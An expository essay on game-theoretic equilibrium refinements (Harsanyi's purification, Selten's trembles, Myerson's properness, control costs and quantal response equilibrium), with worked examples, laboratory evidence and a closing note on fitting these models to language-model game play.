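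Irregular equilibria depend on exact coincidences among the payoffs. If both players' payoff from weak in the tough/weak game is u, the game has an irregular equilibrium only when u is exactly 0, so that weak ties with tough against a tough opponent, or exactly 1, so that they tie against a weak one. Harsanyi proved that if all the payoffs of a normal form are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that the game has an irregular equilibrium is zero. He constructed a polynomial map whose values are games and whose Jacobian is singular exactly where the corresponding equilibrium is irregular. By Sard's theorem, the values that a smooth map takes at its singular points form a set of measure zero, so the games with irregular equilibria do too.

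In *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points*, a companion paper also from 1973, Harsanyi used a family of games with logarithmic payoffs to give a new proof that almost all games have a finite, odd number of equilibria. In van Damme's version, each player's payoff includes a small multiple of the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to their actions. Giving any action zero probability would make the payoff minus infinity, so players use all their actions. As the multiple shrinks to zero, the equilibria of these games trace curves, one ending at each equilibrium of the original game.

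"Almost all" refers to normal forms whose payoffs can vary independently. Game trees usually produce normal forms with built-in ties. In the entry game, for example, fighting and giving way lead to the same payoffs if the entrant stays out, whatever the payoffs at the end points. One therefore cannot assume that the equilibria of a tree are regular. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, put the shocks at the end points of the tree instead.

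### Why the theorem holds

Regularity matters because the implicit function theorem requires it. Suppose a system of equations contains a parameter e and has a solution at e = 0 where its Jacobian is nonsingular. The theorem guarantees exactly one solution nearby for each small e, and that solution changes smoothly with e.

To apply it to the tough/weak game, write G(s) for the cutoff below which a shock falls with probability s. For shocks spread evenly between −1 and 1, G(s) = 2s − 1. If player 1 is tough with probability s₁ and player 2 with probability s₂, each player's cutoff rule is optimal when

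0.6 − s₂ − e·G(s₁) = 0 and 0.6 − s₁ − e·G(s₂) = 0.

At e = 0 these are the indifference conditions of the original game, and their solution is 0.6 for both players. The Jacobian at this solution has a nonzero determinant, −1, so a single path of solutions leads away from the mixed equilibrium as e grows. The solution initially changes at a rate of −G(0.6) = −0.2 per unit of e, which agrees with the exact value of 0.598 at e = 0.01.

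Larger games also have actions that an equilibrium leaves unused. Because a regular equilibrium is quasi-strict, those actions are worse than the ones in use by a definite amount. Small enough shocks cannot make them attractive, so the proof can apply the same argument to the actions in use. The proof must also show that the disturbed games have no other equilibria. If they did for arbitrarily small e, some sequence of these extra equilibria would converge to an equilibrium of the original game. But each equilibrium of the original game has only one equilibrium of the disturbed game close to it, which the proof has already counted.

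*A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem* (Govindan, Reny and Robson, 2003) proves the theorem in six pages. According to Doraszelski and Escobar, who adapt the proof to games that move between states over time, it relies on a fixed-point argument and on the fact that regular equilibria are quasi-strict and change uniquely and continuously when payoffs change slightly.

The tough/weak game shows how such an argument can work. For any guess s at the probability of tough, weak's random payoff can be replaced with a fixed one, 0.4 + e·G(s), which is the payoff from weak for a player at the cutoff. This gives an ordinary game without private information, and in its mixed equilibrium the probability of tough is 0.6 − e·G(s). That probability is within e of 0.6 and varies continuously with s. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some guess therefore equals the probability it produces, and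 this gives an equilibrium of the disturbed game. At e = 0.1, a guess of 0.6 produces 0.58. Repeating the calculation with each new value gives 0.584 and then 0.5832, approaching the 0.5833 found earlier.

The short proof also makes weaker assumptions about the shocks. They need not have a density, as long as ties between actions have probability zero whatever the opponents do. But it guarantees only that the disturbed game has at least one equilibrium near each regular equilibrium, whereas Harsanyi's version guarantees exactly one.

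### What does a mixed strategy mean?

In Harsanyi's account, a mixed strategy describes what a player's opponents don't know. Van Damme finds this more convincing than the idea that people make important decisions by tossing a coin. Other theorists have questioned both interpretations. *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein, 1991) argues more broadly that theorists' use of the word "strategy" doesn't match its conventional meaning.

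People do sometimes randomise on purpose. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, give examples of poker players who bluff, governments that audit taxpayers and shops that offer discounts at random. But they doubt that a mixed equilibrium captures the motive. A tax authority is not indifferent among audit rates. It wants taxpayers to know how often it audits, to influence their behaviour.

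A player's choice might instead depend on something private that has no effect on payoffs, such as a mood. Osborne and Rubinstein have three objections to this interpretation. First, people usually have reasons for what they do, and a factor that doesn't affect payoffs doesn't give them one. Second, behaviour would be fragile. If a manager's decisions depended on what they ate for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset everyone's expectations. Third, anyone who applies the model to a real case, such as price competition, should identify the private factors, which theorists rarely do.

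Harsanyi's shocks answer the objection about reasons because they affect the player's own payoff. A modeller must still name the private factors, which is harder here because they must matter to the player, stay hidden from opponents, be independent across players and vary continuously. Someone playing matching pennies for small change, for example, may have no private preference for heads or tails.

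Van Damme (1983), in *Incomplete Information*, considers it more realistic that players are always slightly unsure of their opponents' payoffs than that they know them exactly. A payoff table is a simplified description and probably doesn't capture everything each player cares about. The theorem also shows that, for a regular equilibrium, any distribution of shocks that meets the conditions leads to the same limit, so a theorist needs to believe only that some such shocks exist and doesn't have to identify them.

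This reply is less persuasive as an account of motives. As the shocks shrink, so does each player's reason to act on them. In the tough/weak game at e = 0.01, no player gains more than about 0.012 by taking the better action, so a player who ignored their own shock would lose almost nothing. The theorem doesn't guarantee that people respond to differences this small.

The fragility objection still partly holds. Suppose that at e = 0.01 everyone's liking for weak rises, so that the shocks range from −0.5 to 1.5. In the new equilibrium, the probability that players are tough barely changes, from 0.598 to 0.593, but the cutoff moves from 0.196 to 0.686. If players kept their old cutoff, only about 35% of them would be tough, and each weak player could gain at least 0.23 by switching. So they would have a good reason to adjust, but the theorem doesn't show how they would find the new cutoff.

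A mixed equilibrium can also be interpreted in terms of beliefs without the shocks. It is then a set of shared beliefs about each player, in which every action that the others consider possible is a best response. Players need not randomise or have hidden preferences. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this interpretation predicts very little, since it implies only that each player will choose some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In matching pennies, this allows any behaviour, including playing heads every time. Harsanyi's model does predict frequencies, because the distribution of shocks determines how often each action is best.

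Harsanyi's account also leaves out an older reason for mixing, to avoid being predictable. In matching pennies, a player who tosses the coin loses nothing on average if the opponent learns of the plan, while a player who has settled on heads loses 1. Reny and Robson restore this motive for two-player games in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (2004). They leave the payoffs unchanged and instead make each player privately informed about how likely they think the opponent is to find out their mixed strategy. In almost all such games, every regular equilibrium can again be approximated by equilibria in which nearly every type of player strictly prefers what they do. But the preferred choice may now be a mixture, so the equilibrium probabilities combine deliberate randomising with the opponent's uncertainty about the player.

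## Does either model describe imperfectly rational players?

In both models, players sometimes choose an action that looks inferior in the original payoff table. In Selten's model, the player intended the better action and chose the other by mistake. Harsanyi's players always choose what is best for them given payoffs that nobody else can see, so they seem erratic only to an observer who relies on the table.

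The tough/weak game shows how this impression arises. With shocks of scale 0.1, being tough has an expected payoff of about 0.417, while being weak pays 0.4 in the original table. An observer would conclude that the 42% of players who choose weak are each giving up 0.017, but none of them would gain by being tough.

The two kinds of noise also differ in how they treat large and small losses. A minimum probability of 0.01 applies to an action whether it lowers the player's payoff slightly or greatly. A theorist may set lower minimums for actions that lose more, but Selten's definition does not require it. In a disturbed game, a player never chooses an action whose expected payoff is far enough below the best one. If every shock lies between −1 and 1, shocks of scale e can change the difference between two expected payoffs by at most 2e. With e at 0.01, nobody chooses an action whose expected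 payoff before the shocks is more than 0.02 below the best one. Small payoff shocks may therefore explain why a shopper picks the slightly more expensive of two similar products, but not why a pilot lands with the wheels up.

### A test of equilibria or a theory of behaviour?

Neither author set out to describe how people err. Harsanyi (1973) subtitled *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* "a new rationale for mixed-strategy equilibrium points". Selten wanted to exclude irrational plans in parts of a game that play never reaches, according to the abstract of *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. Selten thought that absolutely rational players cannot make mistakes, but that equilibria in game trees are hard to interpret unless mistakes are possible. Selten therefore treated complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality.

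Players make mistakes at a measurable rate in each perturbed game, but these rates fall to zero in the limit, and the mistakes then matter only in determining which equilibria are accepted. The definition also accepts an equilibrium if at least one sequence of trembles supports it, whereas a theory of error would have to specify which trembles occur. Van Damme accordingly treats refinements as tests of whether a norm of behaviour is self-enforcing, meaning that rational players who all know the norm have no reason to depart from it. How players come to adopt a norm, and which one they are likely to adopt, are separate questions.

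One can even define the test without assuming that players make mistakes. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) characterise perfect and proper equilibrium through the beliefs and preferences of rational players. Their players have a main hypothesis about what the opponents will do and use further hypotheses only to break ties. In the earlier two-by-two game, if the row player's main hypothesis is that the column player chooses R, U and D give the same payoff. If the next hypothesis is L, the row player chooses U over D, even though the main hypothesis gives L zero probability.

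Still, it is hard to see why ties should be broken this way unless real opponents are a little unpredictable. A row player who is certain that the opponent will play R has no reason to avoid D. Van Damme also quotes Robert Aumann's view that we should judge a solution concept mainly by the insight it gives into social life, and less by how plausible its definition seems. By that standard, it does matter whether people behave as the concept predicts.

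The perturbed game is more useful than its limit against an opponent who errs at a known rate. With realistic minimum probabilities, it is a crude theory of imperfect players, whereas perfect equilibrium is not, because it takes those probabilities to zero. Suppose a safe action yields 0, while a risky one yields 1 if the opponent acts as intended and −1,000 if the opponent slips. If the opponent's intended action is strictly better for them than any other, the equilibrium with the risky action is strict and survives all sufficiently small trembles. But against someone who slips one time in a hundred, the risky action has an expected payoff of −9.01. It is better than the safe one only if slips are rarer than one in 1,001.

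### Is a costly slip as likely as a cheap one?

In *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, Myerson (1978) proposed that if one mistake would lower a player's payoff more than another, the player is much less likely to make it.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **B** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

The game has three Nash equilibria, (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R). Without B and R, T would weakly dominate M, and only (T, L) would be perfect. Adding B and R makes (M, C) perfect, even though B never does better than M and R never does better than C. If the column player intends C and trembles to L and R with probability 0.01 each, T's expected payoff is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08 and M's is −0.07, so the row player prefers M.

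This works only because the row player fears a disastrous slip as much as a trivial one. If the row player trembles in the same way, slipping from C to L costs the column player 0.01, while slipping to R costs 6.95. To exclude such cases, Myerson calls a completely mixed profile s ε-proper if, for every player i and any two actions a and b,

uᵢ(s\a) < uᵢ(s\b) implies sᵢ(a) ≤ ε · sᵢ(b).

A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero.

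In the example, B is always worse than M for the row player, so its probability is at most ε. R is better than L only against B, so when B is this rare, the column player does worse with R than with L. R can therefore be at most ε times as likely as L. If ε is 0.01 and the column player trembles to L with probability 0.01, R has probability at most 0.0001. At that maximum, the row player expects 0.0091 from T and −0.0007 from M, and so no longer wants to play M. (T, L) is the only proper equilibrium. Myerson proves that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that every proper equilibrium is perfect.

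Properness ranks mistakes too sharply to describe people well. (M, C) already fails if L is more than twice as likely as R, but properness requires the probability of the mistake with the smaller loss, relative to that of the other, to grow without limit. This holds even if one mistake lowers the player's payoff by 1.00 and the other by 1.01, a difference that a careless player would hardly notice.

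Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2017), in *Fall back proper equilibrium*, raise a different objection, that Myerson's players are passive and nothing explains why worse mistakes should be less likely. In their alternative, outside events may block any action with a small probability, so players decide beforehand on a first choice, a second choice and so on. If the probability of a block is 0.01, a player with three actions takes the first choice with probability 0.99, the second with probability 0.0099 and the third with probability 0.000099. Nobody gains by listing a worse action ahead of a better one, so self-interest explains why worse actions are less likely, as Myerson assumed.

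Every equilibrium that passes this test is proper. In two-player games, every proper equilibrium passes, but with three players some can fail because they depend on a convenient pattern of unlikely mistakes that no player would choose. But a player whose first choice is unavailable has not made a mistake. Kleppe and colleagues therefore give a good reason to accept properness as a test, but much less reason to expect real slips to follow the same order.

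### Paying for precision

If players' mistakes depend on how much payoff they would lose, a theory should also explain how common mistakes are. Van Damme (1991), in *Control Costs*, credits Selten with the idea of studying games in which players can make fewer mistakes by being more careful, but care takes effort.

Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, give a simple version. They keep Selten's lapses, in which a fixed mechanism overrides the intended strategy with probability ε, but let the player choose ε along with the strategy. The player's payoff is

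expected payoff in the game − δ · v(ε),

where v is the cost of keeping lapses down to ε, and δ is the weight of that cost. The cost rises ever faster as ε falls and becomes infinite at zero, so nobody eliminates mistakes completely.

Let ℓ be the expected loss from a lapse, compared with a best response. The player reduces ε until the cost of a little more care equals the expected saving, which happens when −v′(ε) = ℓ/δ. For the cost function v(ε) = ε − ln ε, the solution is

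ε = δ/(δ + ℓ).

If δ is 0.01, a player lapses about one time in 1,000 when they would lose 10 by it, about one time in 100 when they would lose 1, and half the time when they would lose only 0.01.

As δ goes to zero, so does the effort that precision takes, and players become fully rational. Van Damme and Weibull ask which strategy profiles are limits of equilibria of these games. Every finite game has at least one such limit, and all such limits are Nash equilibria. Every strict equilibrium is a limit, as is every equilibrium in which the players use all their actions. But some limits are not perfect equilibria, as the following game shows.

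| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

T weakly dominates B, so only (T, L) is perfect. Suppose a lapse leads to either action with probability 1/2, and δ is 0.01. A lapse costs the column player 1, so the column player lapses about 1% of the time and plays R about 0.5% of the time. For the row player, B is then only about 0.01 worse than T, and a lapse costs half of that. The row player has so little to lose that they lapse about two-thirds of the time and play B about one-third of the time. Lowering δ doesn't change this, because the danger from R shrinks as fast as the cost of care. In the limit, the row player still plays B with probability 1/3. (Van Damme and Weibull put it at 1/4, but their condition for the best ε gives 1/3.)

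They also argue that a perfect equilibrium can fail. Their example adds a third action, M, for the column player in the same game. M always gives the column player 1. Against M, the row player gets 0 from T and 2 from B.

(T, L) is still perfect, since a theorist can choose trembles that make R more likely than M. But choosing M instead of L lowers the column player's payoff by 1, and choosing R lowers it by 2. If controlling each action takes separate effort, M becomes the more common mistake, which makes B better than T.

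The logarithmic payoffs from Harsanyi's proof that the number of equilibria is odd can serve as control costs, since they penalise a player for making any action too rare. With a weight of 0.01 on the logarithms, the column player chooses M with probability 0.0099 and R with probability 0.0050. The row player chooses B about 62% of the time, and this share hardly changes as the weight goes to zero. A mistake that loses twice as much payoff is about half as common, so mistakes become rarer much more gradually than under Myerson's ranking. The logarithmic payoffs still eliminate (M, C) in Myerson's game, because slipping from M to T there loses so little that players would barely try to prevent it. In general, though, control costs do not justify properness, a result that Kleppe and colleagues attribute to van Damme.

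How often different mistakes occur can also decide which equilibrium a population reaches. Suppose two people who both choose A earn 3 each, and two who both choose B earn 4 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose A earns 2 and the other earns 0. In models from 1993, members of a population adapt to one another's past choices and occasionally err. If mistakes are equally common in every situation, the population eventually spends almost all its time at A, the safer choice. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that a theorist who can set a different mistake rate for each situation can obtain B instead. Van Damme and Weibull use control costs to restrict the choice of mistake rates. A person who errs loses 3 when everyone else chooses A and 2 when everyone else chooses B, so people take more care at A, and the population is even less likely to leave it.

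Control costs therefore explain why people are careless when little is at stake, which neither Selten's trembles nor Myerson's ranking does. But the theorist must still choose the cost function, and the players must know how much payoff they would lose by a lapse before they can decide how careful to be. People who err because they misjudge the stakes do not fit this model. Van Damme mentions an alternative by Dale Stahl in which a player who makes no effort chooses all actions equally often, and the control cost rises as the player reduces randomness, measured by entropy. This cost leads to the logit rule, under which better actions are more likely but never certain.

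### Slips and flawed players

Selten's lapses are independent, so a mistake now does not make another more likely later. An example of van Damme's, which adds a move to the entry game, shows why this assumption is controversial. Before the entrant decides, the established firm can accept a settlement that gives each firm a payoff of 4. If it refuses, they play the entry game, in which it can earn at most 3, so refusing is a mistake whatever happens next.

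Suppose the established firm refuses. If this was a slip and the firm has a 0.01 chance of slipping again, it will almost certainly give way, and the entrant can expect 2.97 from entering. But the entrant has just seen the firm act against its own interests, and Van Damme sees no convincing reason for the entrant to have to trust that the firm's next move will be rational. If the entrant thinks the probability of a fight is above 2/3, it should stay out.

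A behavioural type makes this suspicion precise. Suppose that with probability μ the established firm follows a fixed plan to refuse every settlement and fight every entrant. Otherwise it is rational and refuses only by mistake, with probability ε. After a refusal, the probability that the firm is the stubborn type is

μ / [μ + (1 − μ)ε].

If μ is 0.03 and ε is 0.01, this is about 0.76. Entering then has an expected payoff of about 0.73, less than the 1 from staying out. The result would be nearly the same if the probabilities were three in a million and one in a million. If both are 0.01, the two explanations are about equally likely, and the entrant should enter. Even when both probabilities are tiny, the entrant's best choice depends on their ratio.

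Repetition makes the difference larger. In Selten's chain-store game of 1978, a chain faces possible competitors in one town after another. Trockel recounts in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* that the chain never fights them in the only perfect equilibrium. Suppose it nevertheless fights the first five. If each fight is an independent slip with probability 0.01, the chance of five in a row is one in ten billion, yet the sixth competitor should still expect the chain to give way. But if there was initially even a one-in-a-million chance that the chain always fights, that explanation is now 10,000 times as likely as five slips. A rational chain might then fight early competitors to gain a reputation that deters later ones, as two groups of economists showed in 1982. Once competitors expect this, a fight is weaker evidence that the chain always fights, because a rational chain might also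 have chosen to fight.

*Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* accepts that explaining deviations as the trembles of otherwise rational players is logically consistent, but questions whether it is empirically plausible. Van Damme replies to some critics that their objection applies to more than trembles. An equilibrium assigns each player a strategy for the whole game, and everyone continues to expect that strategy whatever has happened so far, so anyone who wants players to revise their expectations after a surprise is objecting to this way of describing equilibrium.

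Behavioural types allow for such revision, but then a theorist must decide which types to include. For example, a firm that refuses every settlement and then always gives way would make the entrant more confident. Assuming independent slips seems reasonable for a mistyped order or a misread card, but less so for a player who has misunderstood the rules or a faulty computer program, because the same error is likely to recur.

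*Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (Aumann, 1995) lists trembles and "crazy" perturbations as separate topics. Behavioural types, like Harsanyi's shocks, are private information about a player. But a behavioural type is very unusual and very rare, whereas in a disturbed game everyone's payoffs are slightly unusual. Small payoff shocks could not explain why the established firm refused the settlement, since refusing lowers its payoff by at least 1.

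The table compares Selten's and Harsanyi's models as accounts of error. For Selten's, it assumes separate trembles at each decision point.

| | Selten's perturbed game | Harsanyi's disturbed game |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of error** | Players intend the best action but sometimes take another by accident | Players make no errors; private payoffs make some choices look wrong |
| **Sensitivity to cost** | None required; a ruinous slip may be as likely as a harmless one | Very high; only choices that look slightly inferior can occur |
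| **Who knows what** | Everyone knows the payoffs and the probabilities of slips | Players know their own shocks and the distributions of everyone else's |
| **What a surprising move signals** | An accident, with no bearing on what the player will do next | Slightly unusual payoffs; a move that looks very costly has no explanation |

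## What happens when the errors do not vanish?

Harsanyi's shocks and Selten's trembles both shrink to zero, so neither limit predicts how often real people will choose each action. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) keeps the noise at a fixed size. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines it as a state in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but still sometimes choose the worse ones, and correctly expect the others to do the same.

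### A disturbed game with lasting shocks

In its original form, quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is an equilibrium of a disturbed game whose shocks do not shrink to zero. If action a has an expected payoff of πₐ, the player sees πₐ + εₐ/λ, where εₐ is a private shock, and takes the action with the highest total. λ is the player's precision, and 1/λ corresponds to the scale e in Harsanyi's model. Experimenters usually estimate λ from their data. Each action has a single shock, whereas Harsanyi's model has one for every combination of actions. The shocks can be arbitrarily large, so every action has positive probability.

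The shocks can represent private tastes, as in Harsanyi's account, or errors in working out an expected payoff, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. The equations are the same in both cases, but in the second the players make mistakes.

### The logit formula from payoff shocks

Most applications assume that the shocks are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, in which a shock is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). This gives a simple formula for the choice probabilities.

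Multiply every total by λ, which doesn't change which is highest, and write wₐ for exp(λπₐ). The probability that action a's total is below t is then exp(−wₐe⁻ᵗ). Because the shocks are independent, the probability that every total is below t is the product of these terms, exp(−We⁻ᵗ), where W is the sum of the w's. The density of the highest total at t is therefore We⁻ᵗexp(−We⁻ᵗ). The part of it that comes from action a being the highest is wₐe⁻ᵗexp(−We⁻ᵗ), a share of wₐ/W whatever t is. So the player chooses a with probability

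P(a) = exp(λπₐ) / Σ_b exp(λπ_b).

This is the logit rule. With two actions, only the payoff difference matters. If one action pays 1 more than the other, the player chooses it 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 99.3% of the time when λ is 5.

### The same formula from a cost of care

The entropy-based control cost that van Damme credits to Stahl leads to the same rule without any shocks. Suppose the player chooses the probabilities y directly and maximises

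Σₐ yₐπₐ − (1/λ) Σₐ yₐ ln yₐ.

The second sum is lowest when all actions are equally likely and rises as the player concentrates on fewer of them. At the best choice of probabilities, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so πₐ − (1/λ)(ln yₐ + 1) must be the same for every action. Then ln yₐ equals λπₐ plus a constant, and yₐ is proportional to exp(λπₐ), as before.

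Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) show in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* that this extends beyond the logit rule. If the payoff shocks have a positive density everywhere and the resulting choice probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs, there is a cost function V(y) such that a player who maximises Σ yₐπₐ − V(y) chooses every action with the same probability as the player with the shocks.

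Their proof starts from a symmetry. A small rise in action b's payoff lowers the probability of a by as much as the same rise in a's payoff lowers the probability of b, because both effects depend on how often the two actions nearly tie for best. The choice probabilities are therefore the slopes of a single function W(π), the expected payoff of a player who picks the best action after seeing the shocks. The cost V(y) is the maximum of Σ yₐπₐ − W(π) over π. For extreme-value shocks, this gives the entropy cost.

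The converse is false, because some costs of care produce patterns of behaviour that payoff shocks cannot. One example is the cost −Σ ln yₐ, the logarithmic term from Harsanyi's proof that the number of equilibria is odd. When a player with this cost has four or more actions, no distribution of shocks reproduces the player's choices.

By the theorem, if a model of players with private payoff shocks fits the choice frequencies, a model in which players err because care takes effort fits them equally well. Frequencies alone therefore cannot show that the players made no mistakes. Other evidence might, since a player who slipped would want to take the move back, unlike one with an unusual taste.

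Payoff shocks can even reproduce Selten's fixed lapses. Suppose that with probability 0.02 one of a player's two actions, picked at random, earns a bonus of a million, and that otherwise there is no shock. The player then chooses each action with probability at least 0.01, however bad it is in the original game. The choice frequencies in the two models differ because Harsanyi's shocks are common and small, while Selten's lapses behave like rare, enormous shocks.

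### The two-by-two game with lasting noise

In the two-by-two game from the first section, (U, L) gives each player 1 and (D, R) gives each 2. U is better than D by exactly the probability that the column player chooses L, and the column player is in the same position. In the logit QRE, both therefore choose their first action with a probability p that solves

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λp)).

| Precision λ | Probability of U (and of L) | Expected payoff of each player |
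|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.00 |

More precise players earn less here, because they make fewer of the mistakes that sometimes lead to the outcome that pays 2. As λ grows, play approaches (U, L), the only perfect equilibrium. It cannot approach (D, R), because U is never worse than D and so always has a probability of at least 1/2.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that as the noise in a logit QRE vanishes, its limits are Nash equilibria, and that in almost all games the logit rule can be used to select exactly one of them. They also showed, with a three-by-three game, that the limit need not be trembling-hand perfect. The same is true in a smaller game from the previous section. In that game, B gives the row player the same payoff as T against L but 2 less against R, the column player always gets 2 more from L than from R, and only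 (T, L) is perfect.

In the logit QRE at λ = 5, the column player chooses R with probability 0.000045. T is then better than B by only 0.00009, and the row player chooses T with probability 0.5001. Raising λ doesn't make the row player favor T, because T's advantage over B shrinks exponentially as λ rises. In the limit the row player still chooses B half the time, even though T weakly dominates it. With Van Damme and Weibull's control costs, the row player chooses B one-third of the time in the same game. How often a careless player chooses a weakly dominated action thus depends on the exact form of the noise, even when the noise is very small.

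### What do people do in the laboratory?

Some evidence comes from games in which Nash equilibrium predicts that players will never choose a certain action. In a prisoner's dilemma run by Russell Cooper and colleagues in 1996, two players who cooperated earned 8 each and two who defected earned 3.5 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 10 and left the other with 0. Defecting always earns more, and the experimenters kept matching players with new partners at random, yet players cooperated in 20–25% of their choices in the second half of the experiment. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, compare this with a logit QRE at λ = 0.4, where the cooperation rate is about 22%.

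Goeree and colleagues use the same λ for a battle of the sexes game that Cooper's group ran in 1989. In the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the less favoured action 25% of the time. The logit QRE predicts about 39%, and the observed frequency was 37%. Goeree and colleagues caution that there is no general reason to expect one value of λ to fit different experiments.

The volunteer's dilemma is a harder test because Nash equilibrium and QRE predict opposite effects of group size. Everyone in a group receives 0.8 if at least one member volunteers, and volunteering costs 0.2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, the probability that nobody volunteers rises with group size, from 12.5% with three members to 22% with twelve. In a logit QRE, noise keeps each member's probability of volunteering above about 10% at the precision estimated from the data, so the probability that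 nobody volunteers eventually falls towards zero as the group grows. In an experiment that Goeree, Holt and Angela Smith published in 2017, groups without a volunteer became steadily rarer as group size rose from 3 to 12.

The best-known test is asymmetric matching pennies, in which the row player wins more by matching on one side of the coin than on the other.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
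| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If the 8 were a 2, both players would choose each action half the time in equilibrium. As in the first section's version of the game, raising the row player's prize should change only the behaviour of the column player, who should now choose Left one time in eight. But in a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt with these payoff ratios, 96% of row players chose Top (recounted in Foster, *Do Language Models Mix?*, 2026).

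QRE predicts this response to one's own payoff. Top is better than Bottom by 8c − 1, where c is the probability of Left, and noise keeps the column player from reducing c all the way to 1/8. Solving the logit equations for both players gives the following probabilities.

| Precision λ | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 33% |
| 2 | 82% | 22% |
| 10 | 60% | 13% |
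| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% |

The model predicts the right direction, but its probability of Top never exceeds about 85% at any precision, well short of 96%. The simple model has also fit poorly in other studies. Haile and colleagues report that in 2000 McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber could not fit games of this kind with one precision for both players, and proposed a separate one for each. In 2003 Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with independent, identically distributed shocks in an asymmetric matching pennies game, then fitted the data by adding risk aversion. So QRE explains why people respond to their own payoffs, but fitting the size of the response often requires an extra parameter.

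*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends QRE to sequential games by applying it to the agent normal form, which gives each decision point its own noise. One application is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passing. The first player takes at once in every Nash equilibrium, but fewer than 10% of first players did so in McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 experiments.

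Noise may not be the only reason. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) compares this version of QRE with a model in which players differ in how many steps of reasoning they expect of others. Adding quantal responses to the second model improved its fit in every class of centipede game tested, and the combined model did better than QRE in some classes. These results support payoff-sensitive noise more strongly than QRE's assumption that players correctly anticipate one another's behaviour.

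### Can QRE fit any data?

Haile and colleagues proved that unrestricted QRE can fit any behavior in any normal-form game, as long as every action has positive probability. This is true even if the shocks average zero and are independent across actions, provided their distributions may differ. It is also true if the distributions are identical but the shocks may be correlated.

*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives an example in which one action pays 1 and another pays 2. Only the worse action's payoff is subject to a shock, which is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, and so averages zero. The player then chooses the worse action 90% of the time. A researcher who may pick the shocks after seeing the data can explain any frequency in this way, so a good fit in a single game is evidence for QRE only if the researcher restricted the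 shocks beforehand.

In their reply, Goeree and colleagues restrict the choice probabilities directly. A *regular* QRE must satisfy four axioms:

- every action has positive probability;
- the probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs;
- an action becomes more likely if its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same;
- an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

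The last axiom alone rules out many combinations of choice probabilities. In the matching pennies game above, if the row player chose Top less than half the time, Left would be the column player's better action, so its probability would be above 1/2. But Top is better for the row player whenever the probability of Left is above 1/8, so the row player would choose Top more than half the time, which is a contradiction. In every regular QRE, therefore, the probability of Top is at least 1/2 and the probability of Left is between 1/8 and 1/2. In a similar game, Goeree and colleagues calculate that only one-sixth of possible combinations of frequencies are compatible with a regular QRE. They also prove that the row player's probability of choosing the favoured action must rise with its prize.

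Independent, identically distributed shocks that can take any value meet the axioms, so the usual logit model could never fit everything. Haile and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that every application they knew of had assumed such shocks. Both sides agree that QRE's testable content comes from assumptions about the noise, but they differ on how natural those assumptions are. It may be reasonable, for instance, for an unfamiliar action to have larger shocks than a familiar one. Suppose three actions pay 1, 2 and 3, and only the first has large shocks, with a variance of 10. The player chooses the first about 26% of the time and almost never chooses the second, although the second pays more on average. Goeree and colleagues, who give this example, put the first action's share at about half. They add that they know of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

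Comparing games also requires assuming that the distribution of shocks stays the same when the payoffs change, and the evidence for this is mixed. According to Haile and colleagues, a single distribution explained how behaviour changed across versions of one game, the traveller's dilemma, but a formal test in another study rejected a fixed distribution, and a third study found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games. Other studies found that the best-fitting distribution changes as players gain experience.

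In the logit model, multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so higher stakes should make choices much more consistent. But when Susan Laury and Holt raised the stakes in their experiment from several dollars to several hundred, choices did not become less variable. Goeree and colleagues suggest a rule based on ratios of payoffs for such cases. An estimate of λ from one game is therefore an uncertain guide to how the same opponent will err in another.

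### Do language models play like noisy humans?

In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) fitted the same models to 201,600 one-shot decisions by six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. The AI systems played twelve two-by-two games that Selten and Thorsten Chmura had earlier run with people. The researchers measured the distance between predicted and observed outcomes by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The best-fitting logit QRE had an average divergence of 0.009 for the human players and 0.243 when AI systems played AI systems.

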